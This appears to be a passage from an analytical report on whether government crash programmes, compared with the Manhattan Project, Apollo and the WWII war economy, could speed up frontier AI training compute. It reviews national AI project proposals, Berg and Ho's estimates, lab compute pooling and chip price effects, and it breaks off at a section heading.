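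Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after Congress provided the first money and about three and a half years after spending peaked. NASA spent about $3.8 billion in 1970, down more than a third from 1966. The last landing took place in December 1972.

Apollo cost $19.4 billion in all, a third of which went on the Saturn V rocket. NASA had to design and test machines that no one had built before, and a larger budget can shorten that work only so much. The Manhattan Project faced the same difficulty but moved faster, partly because its managers were willing to pay for plants they might not need.

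The Manhattan Project and Apollo both responded to a foreign threat with one clear goal, and the government was the only customer for the result. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with American energy research after the oil shock of 1973. President Jimmy Carter called that effort the "moral equivalent of war", yet its funding peaked at 0.1% of GDP. Its goals conflicted, and private companies had to want the technology it produced. A list of famous crash programmes makes large surges look more likely than they are, because it leaves out emergencies like this one, where politicians used the language of war but the budget rose only modestly.

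### Thirty-nine times the spending in three years

The war economy was far larger than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The spending figures below come from *U.S. Defense Spending*, a table of military budgets since 1925, and are not adjusted for inflation. They cover fiscal years, which then ended in June. The output figures cover calendar years and come from Tassava's survey of the American wartime economy. The last four columns are multiples of the 1940 level.

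| Year | Military spending | Share of GDP | Spending | Aircraft output | Ship output | Steel output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $1.7 billion | 1.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1941 | $6.4 billion | 5.0% | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1942 | $25.7 billion | 17.8% | 15 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 1943 | $66.7 billion | 37.0% | 39 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| 1944 | $79.1 billion | 37.8% | 47 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 1.5 |

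Military spending grew 3.4× a year from 1940 to 1943, then levelled off. Inflation explains little of this growth, since prices rose by only about a quarter between 1940 and 1944. The cost of the largest AI training runs has recently grown at almost the same rate, 3.5× a year, but from a base of a few million dollars. Military spending was still growing this fast when it made up more than a sixth of the economy.

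Sources disagree a little about defence's share of GDP. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* puts it above 40% in both 1943 and 1944. Tassava gives only 32% for 1943, but the underlying inflation-adjusted spending figure seems to be about $10 billion too low, because comparing it with the unadjusted budget would imply that prices were higher in 1943 than in 1944.

Most of the increase went into equipment and buildings. Military investment in physical capital rose from 0.9% of GDP in 1940 to 30.4% in 1943, according to the U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2003, Historical Tables*. By then it made up about four fifths of all military spending. Its share of GDP grew 3.2× a year, and its dollar value grew about 4× a year because GDP was rising too. This investment is the best historical match for spending on AI data centres, which also goes into physical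 capital.

Production of aircraft and ships seems to have risen with no delay after military spending. Military spending reached half of its 1944 level in about the middle of 1942, while output of aircraft and ships reached half of its peak that spring. The likely reason is that budget records show payments, and the government usually paid companies as the work progressed, after it had placed the orders.

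The wait was much longer when measured from the decision to rearm. Aircraft and ship output peaked in 1943, three years after the build-up began. The union leader Walter Reuther proposed in 1940 that carmakers switch to building aircraft, but they fully converted their factories only in 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and did not contribute much to aircraft production until 1943.

Merchant shipbuilding expanded sooner because the government had started before the war. It set up the Maritime Commission in 1936 to revive an industry that had built only 71 ships in seven years. The commission's shipyards produced 106 ships from 1938 to 1940 and nearly as many in 1941. Between 1939 and 1945 they built 5,777. The commission chose simple standard designs and funded newcomers such as Henry Kaiser, who had never built ships but knew how to organise mass production. Workers welded hulls instead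 of riveting them.

### How the government took a third of the economy

The US government had to limit private buying in order to use more than a third of the country's output. If it had only increased its own spending, households and companies would have competed with it for the same goods, and prices would have risen sharply. The government used taxes and bonds to reduce what people could spend, and controls on prices and materials to decide who got what.

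The number of Americans who had to pay federal taxes rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945. Employers began deducting income tax from paychecks, so the money came in steadily. Federal revenue rose from $8.7 billion in 1941 to $45 billion in 1945, or from about 8% of GDP to more than 20%. Even so, taxes paid for only 45% of the war's $304 billion cost.

**War bonds.** The government borrowed the rest. Tassava reports that 85 million Americans bought more than $185 billion of war bonds by 1946, often through automatic payroll deductions. The National WWII Museum counts $136 billion from the seven national bond drives. The bonds paid 2.9% a year if held for ten years, less than inflation. But buyers had few better uses for their money while cars and many other goods were unavailable, and the money they put into bonds did not push up prices.

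**Price control and rationing.** In 1942 a federal agency ordered sellers to keep most prices at their March level, and another limited wage increases to about 15%. Inflation ran at 3.5% a year from April 1942 to June 1946. It had been 10.3% in the six months before and jumped to 28% in the six months after, so the controls partly postponed inflation. Holding prices down also meant shops would sell out of scarce goods such as meat, tyres and petrol, so the government rationed them. Black markets developed alongside rationing.

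**Control of materials.** The Army, the Navy and civilian industry wanted more steel than there was, so money could not determine who got it. In late 1942 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, began allotting steel, aluminium and copper directly to users. The military had also ordered more for 1943 than the economy could make. Donald Nelson, who led the board, persuaded the generals to cut their demands, arguing that an all-out effort in one year would damage production in the next. By then production was limited by physical capacity, which a larger budget would not have raised.

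The Manhattan Project relied on the same system. Groves obtained a higher priority rating for materials within two days of his appointment, which let the project take scarce supplies ahead of others. It also faced little political scrutiny. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check", without knowing what the money was for.

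**Conversion of factories.** Carmakers resisted making weapons, fearing they would lose customers to rivals that kept selling cars, until the government restricted civilian production for everyone. Steel output rose by only about half between 1940 and 1943, while ship output rose more than elevenfold, so most of the steel for the extra ships, tanks and guns had to be diverted from cars and other civilian goods.

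### How much of this applies to AI

The table compares these surges with recent spending on AI, including what the hyperscalers spend outside the United States.

| | Growth a year | Highest share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1943 budget to mid-1944 | about 6× | 0.4% |
| NASA, 1961–1966 | 1.5× | 0.8% |
| All military spending, 1940–1943 | 3.4× | 38% (in 1944) |
| Capex of the five hyperscalers, 2025–2026 | about 2× | 2.4% so far |
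| Largest AI training runs, since 2020 | 3.5× | about 0.002% |

As a share of the economy, private AI spending is already six times the Manhattan Project's peak and three times NASA's. Berg and Ho calculated in 2025 that those peaks were equal to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. In 2027 alone, the five hyperscalers may increase their capital spending by more than either amount. To produce a surge in total AI investment, a government would have to spend well above the levels of these two programmes, the usual precedents.

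Only the war economy is clearly larger, and it drew on idle resources. US unemployment fell from 14.6% of the workforce in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944. Output, adjusted for inflation, rose from $88.6 billion in 1939 to $135 billion in 1944. War production at its peak took about 40% of output, or about $54 billion at the 1944 level, so the $46 billion of growth could have supplied most of it. Some economists, including Robert Higgs, argue that civilian living standards nevertheless stagnated or fell. Without the unused workers and factories, civilians would have had to give up much more.

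AI companies have no comparable slack. They queued for Nvidia's chips in 2023, and in 2026 Microsoft and Anthropic were short of finished data-centre capacity. If a government added a large order, much of the money would at first go into higher prices. The government could use priority orders and price controls to get its chips for less, but other buyers would then go without.

Diverting chip production to AI would also be harder than diverting steel was in the Second World War. The armed forces used so little of the economy's output in 1940 that almost every steel mill and car plant was available for conversion, but the best AI chips already go to AI companies. A government could order chipmakers to switch from phone processors to AI chips, though a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could limit their output, as it has in China.

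The Manhattan Project could get priority for resources partly because it was small. Wellerstein, replying to readers, cited records suggesting that it used about 0.9% of the country's electricity, and estimated that it involved roughly one American in a thousand. A programme of that size can take what it needs without disrupting much else. Doubling or quadrupling today's spending on data centres would disrupt more, because the companies building them are already among the largest buyers of chips and power equipment.

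AI is easier in one respect because data centres are an established product, whereas Groves had to pay for three unproven production methods at once and NASA had to invent a Moon rocket. A gigawatt site typically takes 2.1 years, a little less than the Manhattan Project's two and a half years from approval to test, and xAI was even faster at Colossus 2. A state willing to waste money could probably also beat the typical time by preparing several sites at once and buying generators before it knew which sites would be ready. More money helps less with the training itself. Berg and Ho point out that developers need time for experiments and trial runs before they can safely train a much larger model. Skipping those steps, like skipping the trial plants in 1942, would risk expensive failures at full scale.

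A surge in state spending can also end abruptly. American military spending fell from $83.0 billion in 1945 to $42.7 billion in 1946 and $12.8 billion in 1947. The bomb project's expensive infrastructure declined after the war, and the nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. AI chips would lose their value sooner than most of what the wartime government built, so a state that bought a huge stock and then stopped buying would not stay ahead for long.

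## Proposals for an American national AI project

People who want the American government to build advanced AI itself often call for a new Manhattan Project. By December 2026 the government had started nothing on that scale. The programme that officials compare to the Manhattan Project has commitments of about $7.5 billion, roughly what OpenAI spends on compute in eight weeks. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a full-sized project could by the end of 2027 train a model that was otherwise expected about two years later. Most of that gain would come from chips that private companies were going to buy anyway.

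### A forecast and a recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI development in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. According to the summary on For Our Posterity, training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2×) a year, and better methods were adding about as much again. Aschenbrenner thought these trends made artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expected companies to be racing by then to build a trillion-dollar cluster.

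Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in at that point. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as saying that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would become the country's "most important national defense project". He predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. That period has only just begun, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

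In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published 32 non-binding recommendations to Congress. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk. By 2025 the commission's top recommendation had changed to a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also asked for a national quantum technology program that year, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

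*Two Loops* (2026), a later paper by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives a reason to care less about one giant training run. It argues that China can gain an advantage by using open AI models throughout its factories and collecting the data they produce. Open models take less computing power to deploy, so limits on China's training compute might not prevent this, and a larger American model would not either.

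### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. Its goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026), which is different from training the world's largest model. Most of the work consists of research projects, with 297 in the first year according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

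About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, little of it new. The White House's science adviser told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind. Eleven of them account for $2.4 billion of this in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from the chipmaker AMD (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Microsoft had earlier pledged $60 million, including $40 million of computing and AI credits over three years (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

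Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft from November would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, said that "we are limited by funding". The $1.2 billion would have covered nine days of OpenAI's compute bill.

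If the government and its partners spent the whole $7.5 billion on a data centre at Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, they would get about 230,000 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth of Colossus 2's total.

### Reasons to doubt that a bigger project is coming

Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees nearly every step of making them. For bombers and submarines, it relies on open civilian industry and keeps only the last few steps secret. AI may be more like electricity, which armies need but governments mostly buy. In that case, the government could be one of the AI companies' largest customers without owning any data centres.

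The comparison with electricity is imperfect because only a few companies can afford a frontier cluster, and a rival could copy a finished model by stealing its files. Both facts give the government a reason to get closely involved, but guarding the labs or restricting who can buy chips would cost it far less than running its own project.

Among other critics, Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control of AI and notes that major technological revolutions usually bring calls for it.

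Security problems could slow a national project even if politicians supported it. The 2025 investigation *America's Superintelligence Project* found that American data centres depend on key components from China, many of which an adversary could compromise. Replacing those suppliers would take time, but continuing to buy from them would undermine the secrecy that is supposed to justify the project.

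By 2026, debate in Washington was more about who should own AI companies than about a crash programme. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require certain AI companies to give half of their equity to a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats. Companies might challenge it as unconstitutional. President Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes in AI companies, but the White House had published no details by July. Ackerman (2026) calls for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

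Taking a stake in companies could give the government a say over the chips they already have, though it would not add any new ones. Much of Berg and Ho's estimate depends on this kind of control over existing chips.

### Apollo's budget, spent on chips

Berg and Ho define a national project by three features: the government starts it, private computing resources come under one organisation, and total investment reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They assume political support and ask what the project could physically build, without predicting that it will happen.

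Their first calculation takes NASA's peak share of GDP, which was worth $244 billion a year in 2025, and spends it for three years.

| Step | Figure used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget for hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases, with chips improving 30% a year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | worth $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Price-performance of an H100, in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
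| Switch to 8-bit arithmetic | 2× | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 3.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP at peak speed |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The arithmetic is right. The hardware would equal about 17 million H100s, nearly 12 times what Colossus 2 has now. The total assumes 8-bit operations, which chips do about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. On the 16-bit basis used for the other hypothetical runs in earlier sections, it would be 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

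Berg and Ho's prices have turned out to be high. They imply that each H100-equivalent costs about $57,000 in the first year, including the 20% for everything besides hardware, and $34,000 in the third. By June 2026, Colossus 2 already cost only about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings.

The schedule was optimistic, because three years of spending from July 2025 would last until the middle of 2028, but a 100-day training run has to start by late September 2027 to finish that year. The schedule is more feasible if the project counts chips that companies bought before it began, as Berg and Ho's other calculation does.

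### The same chips, under one owner

Berg and Ho's other method adds up the hardware American companies were likely to own, regardless of the government's budget. They value the country's stock of Nvidia hardware at $99 billion, after allowing for depreciation over four years. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales gives about $230 billion of new hardware a year. Together these purchases come to 27 million H100-equivalents, which a national project could take over.

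The article puts a 100-day run on those chips at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the text but 2 × 10²⁹ in the headline result. The headline figure is consistent with the first calculation's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, which give 1.9 × 10²⁹. Reaching the higher figure would take utilisation of about 64%. The headline figure also fits the claim that the run would be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be only about 5,700 times as large.

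How far ahead of schedule this would be depends on the assumed starting point and growth rate. By the end of 2027, training compute would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it grew 4× a year from GPT-4, or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it grew 5× a year from Grok 4.

| Size of the run | Years ahead, at 4× a year from GPT-4 | Years ahead, at 5× a year from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.4 | 0.9 |
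| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The two-year claim holds at the slower rate, which Epoch AI used in its earlier work on how long scaling could continue. At the faster rate, the project would gain a little over one year. Grok 4 came out a week after the article, so Berg and Ho couldn't have used it as their starting point.

They attribute about one year of the gain to consolidation alone. Putting American AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. Even if the project devoted the same fraction of its compute to its largest training run, that run would be four to five times larger, which is equivalent to 1.0 to 1.2 years of growth at 4× a year.

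Berg and Ho list several ways the estimate could fail. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project but could also cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. A sudden rise in demand could push prices up. Large jumps in scale also cause engineering problems, which they think partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff effort than expected.

### The power estimate is too low

Berg and Ho conclude that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, about the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. Their assumptions make it possible to retrace the number:

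1. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Cooling and other overheads add 10%, for a total of about 1,400 watts.
2. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 38 gigawatts.
3. Newer chips use less energy for the same work. With a 40% improvement each year, the average over the whole stock roughly halves the total, to about 18.5 gigawatts.
4. Multiplying by 40% utilisation gives 7.4 gigawatts.

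The last step looks like a mistake. Chips use power while moving data and waiting for data, as well as while doing arithmetic, so a run at 40% of peak speed needs far more than 40% of peak power. The 40% belongs in the compute estimate, which already includes it.

Real data centres support a higher figure. The table compares estimates of the power needed per H100-equivalent, including one from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario.

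| Basis | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Dean's forecast for 2027 | 550 | 15 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without the 40% step | 685 | 18.5 GW |
| Colossus 2 in November 2026, excluding cooling | 845 | 23 GW |
| OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025 | 1,120 | 30 GW |

Chips made in 2027 should be more efficient than those at Colossus 2, so 15 to 23 gigawatts seems most likely, which is two to three times the published estimate.

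The correction matters most if the project puts all its chips in one place. Berg and Ho thought that 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants due in 2027 could supply the whole cluster, but even a 15-gigawatt cluster would need more power than those plants could provide. They also considered enlarging the site at Abilene, Texas, or the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, which would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. A 23-gigawatt cluster would use about 13% in Texas or nearly 40% in Pennsylvania.

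The project could afford the power plants. At Berg and Ho's price of about $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts, 23 gigawatts of gas plants would cost $25 billion, or 3% of the three-year budget. The government could also put its orders first under the Defense Production Act, which it invoked more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. But power plants above 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, and priority orders would not increase the supply of finished turbines.

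A project that left the chips in private data centres would avoid most of this problem, because those sites already have power. But it would have to train one model across many sites.

### The budget is no longer a surge

Even in 2025, Berg and Ho's budget was close to what they expected companies to spend anyway: $244 billion a year in one calculation and $230 billion in the other. The jump came mainly from giving one organisation nearly all the chips, rather than from extra money.

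Private spending has since far exceeded the Apollo budget. The Congressional Research Service cites projections that AI investment in 2026 will exceed $1 trillion worldwide and reach nearly $600 billion in the United States. If the government added $244 billion without displacing private buyers, it would raise the American total by about 40% and the world total by less than a quarter. Doubling American AI investment would take about 1.9% of GDP a year, more than twice NASA's peak share of GDP.

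If the government started spending $244 billion a year in January 2027, the first year's money would buy about 7.6 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's price. If they all trained one model for 100 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute would reach almost exactly the same level by the end of 2027 if it grew 5× a year from Grok 4, and the government estimate doesn't allow any time for construction. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the total, but the lead would still be much smaller than the one Berg and Ho described.

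Waiting would not help. With chips improving 30% a year, three years of spending would buy about 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, enough for a training run of 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the 5× trend somehow lasted that long, it would reach nearly seven times that amount.

OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. At Colossus 2's power use per H100-equivalent, 12 gigawatts would power about 14 million H100-equivalents. A government that matched Apollo's peak spending and relied only on new purchases would build a smaller fleet in its first year than OpenAI's alone.

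### What pooling the labs could add

Consolidation still offers a real jump in training compute, because no single lab has most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The table uses 16 million. Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual labs tentative, and those for Google's and Meta's labs are rough guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips.

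| User, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's running AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1.0–1.2 million | 6–8% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | about 1.8 million | 11% |
| Meta's frontier AI lab | about 0.8 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 10 million | about 62% |

Pooling the compute of all five labs would have given a national project about 3.6 times as much as OpenAI had, a little below the four to five times that Berg and Ho expected. At a growth rate of 5× per year, compute increases 3.6-fold in 0.8 years.

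A government could increase training compute further by also changing how the labs use their chips. The next table assumes that the government stopped all the labs' other work for 100 days at the end of 2025 and used their chips to train one model at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. If training compute had grown 5× a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

| Chips used | Training compute (FLOP) | Jump factor | Years ahead |
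|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 5.8 × 10²⁷ | 5 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 11 | 1.5 |
| All five labs' | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 19 | 1.8 |
| All AI chips running in the world | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 50 | 2.4 |

OpenAI could have got one year ahead of the trend in training compute without government help, but it would have had to shut down ChatGPT and all its research for three months. Adding the other four labs' compute would have gained less than another year.

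These are upper limits. The chips are in many places and include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nobody has shown publicly that one run can use them all at 40% of peak speed, so a government might have to use only the largest group of similar chips.

The project would take computing power away from its current users. About 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If the other four labs were similar, a project could use the research and training compute of all five, keep their customers online and still perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 1.5 years ahead of the trend. All five labs would have to suspend their experiments, including the ones that would normally show whether such a large run was likely to work.

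Going further would mean cutting off customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about $108 billion in annual revenue, so 100 days without service would cost them around $30 billion. Anthropic uses its revenue to pay for leased chips. The government would probably have to compensate the labs or take over their contracts to keep lenders financing new data centres.

Most of the chips outside the five labs are also in use. They run other companies' models and open models that anyone can download. They are also used to select posts and advertisements for Google and Meta, and to run AI for images, biology and robotics. Roughly half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. Taking these chips would disrupt many businesses that have little to do with frontier AI. Some of the chips are outside the United States, where an American project might have no power to take them.

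The possible gain from pooling compute shrinks as the leading labs grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the world as a whole. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. By then, adding the rest of the world's chips would increase their compute by less than a quarter.

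### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people at almost everything by the end of 2027. Dean's supplement forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25× a year to reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and that the leading company's share will rise from about 5% to between 15% and 20%. In this forecast, the jump in compute comes from ordinary growth and private consolidation, without government funding.

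A year and a half later, the forecast for chips looks good and the one for training runs looks high.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold |
| Leading lab's compute during 2025 | 1 million on average | OpenAI grew from 0.4 to 1.7 million |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | about $1 trillion |
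| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, the largest known) |

Labs may have trained larger models without disclosing it. A simpler explanation is that Dean expected training to take about 40% of a leading lab's compute in 2025 and 2026, whereas Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024.

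Dean's forecast also suggests that Berg and Ho underestimated how much compute a government could pool. In the forecast, the United States has 50 of the world's 60 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2027. If it has the same share of the chips, it would have about 83 million H100-equivalents, three times Berg and Ho's estimate of 27 million. They counted only Nvidia's chips and expected much lower spending.

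Very little of this compute goes into any one model. In the scenario, a company with 14% of the world's AI compute uses 36% of its share, or 5% of the world total, to train a model called Agent-2 by March 2027, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A national project could in principle use several times as much, but the leading company would by then have so much compute that even all the world's chips would give it only five to seven times what it already had.

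In AI 2027, China's government is the first to consolidate computing power, sending all its new chips to a single giant site. Dean expects China's share of world compute to stay near 13%, while the part devoted to frontier AI rises from 2% or 3% to 12%. This four- to sixfold gain equals about one year of growth at the usual rate. Even then, China's combined effort would have less compute than the leading American company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American government uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' compute to the leading company, whose share of the world total rises from about 20% to about 50%.

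## What the cases have in common, and how much of the extra money became training compute

An American national project would get most of its jump from pooling chips rather than from new money, and the earlier cases follow the same pattern. The jump factors in the table compare the largest training run with a trend of 5× growth a year, except for DeepMind's, which uses the growth people could have expected in 2017.

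| Case | Growth of spending | Time taken | Compute gained | Jump factor of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Go programs, 2017 | Almost none, as Google already had the chips | Weeks | 24 to 53 times the previous record run | 2 to 9 |
| Buyers of Nvidia's AI chips, 2023 | 4.6× | 1 year | 5.8× as much computing power sold per quarter | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| xAI, 2024–2026 | From nothing to about $49 billion | 26 months | 1.4 million H100-equivalents at two sites | 0.6 to 0.9 |
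| OpenAI and Anthropic, since 2023 | 3× and 4× a year | 3 years | About 4× a year at OpenAI | No known run above 1 |
| Five hyperscalers, 2023–2026 | About 5× | 3 years | World sales of computing power up 2.5× a year since 2024 | No known run above 1 |
| Gulf, European and Chinese programmes | Plans of $2 billion to $118 billion a year | 3 years so far at Horinger | 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger | 0.06, if all of Horinger trained one model |
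| American war economy, 1940–1943 | 39× | 3 years | None, but aircraft and ship output rose more than 11-fold | Does not apply |
| Proposed national project on Apollo's budget | $244 billion a year | 1 year | 7.6 million H100-equivalents | About 1 |

Only DeepMind clearly beat the trend, and it spent almost nothing extra. Chip buyers raised their spending more than fourfold in 2023, yet the largest runs of the next two years stayed at or below the trend. Extra money can go to higher prices, chips that arrive late, or chips used for other work. Investors may also hold some of it back until they see results.

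### Higher prices

Chip factories can't expand as fast as budgets. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given AI model grows 3.4× a year, while the amount of text that models process has grown about 10× a year. The gap between supply and demand is uncertain, because smaller models that need less computing power process some of the extra text.

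Renting AI chips became more expensive in 2026. By May, the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from October, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent, but in November Nvidia's Colette Kress said that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

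By late November the shortage showed signs of easing. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut the rent it charges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic handed some chips back. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts market prices for two Blackwell models at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour. If SpaceX's prices are also hourly, the cut only brought them from far above the market price to about the same level.

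Advertised prices can also overstate what customers pay. In October, the median advertised price to rent an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transaction prices was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Companies that buy their own hardware faced higher prices too. In April 2026, Microsoft forecast $190 billion of capex for the year, 61% more than in 2025. About $25 billion of that was due to the rising price of memory chips and other components, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Higher prices therefore accounted for roughly a third of the forecast increase of about $72 billion. Without them, the increase would have been about 40%.

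The market research firm TrendForce expects the same across the industry. It forecasts that revenue from AI servers will rise 92% in 2027 while shipments rise only 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The average server would then cost about 41% more. TrendForce also raised its forecast for the growth of nine cloud companies' capex in 2027 from 50% to 60%, partly because equipment costs more and the companies are paying suppliers in advance, so a higher capex forecast doesn't always mean more compute.

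Some of the higher price pays for better machines, since a server built in 2027 will do more arithmetic than one built in 2026. A rough check suggests that buyers still get more for their money each year, though the gain may have shrunk. Nvidia reports that its data-centre revenue grew 110% in the year to October 2026. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the industry's average growth in computing power at 2.5× a year since 2024. If the computing power Nvidia sold grew at that rate, each dollar bought about 19% more than a year earlier. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. The comparison is loose because the revenue includes networking equipment and the 2.5× covers other chipmakers too.

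A worked example shows how prices can absorb part of a surge. Suppose all buyers together spend $100 billion on 2.5 million chips at $40,000 each, and then double their spending. How many more chips they get depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises 1%. Spending S is price P times quantity Q, so

Q ∝ P^e and S = P × Q, which gives Q ∝ S^(e / (1 + e))

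If e is 1, doubling S multiplies Q by √2. The buyers get about 3.5 million chips at nearly $57,000 each, instead of the 5 million they could have bought at the old price.

| Elasticity of supply | Chips bought with twice the money | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26× | 59% |
| 1 | 1.41× | 41% |
| 3 | 1.68× | 19% |
| Unlimited | 2× | none |

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 would fit an elasticity of about 0.9 if servers did not improve, but they do, so the real figure is probably higher. Elasticity also rises over time as chipmakers open new factories.

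A single company can avoid most of this effect. If a company with 10% of the market doubles its spending alone, total spending rises by only 10%. With an elasticity of 1, the price rises by about 5%, so the company gets 1.9 times as many chips as before and everyone else gets about 5% fewer. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects the two labs to outbid other buyers because they can earn more from each chip. Higher prices are a much bigger obstacle for a government, or for all the hyperscalers at once, than for one lab.

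### Late deliveries

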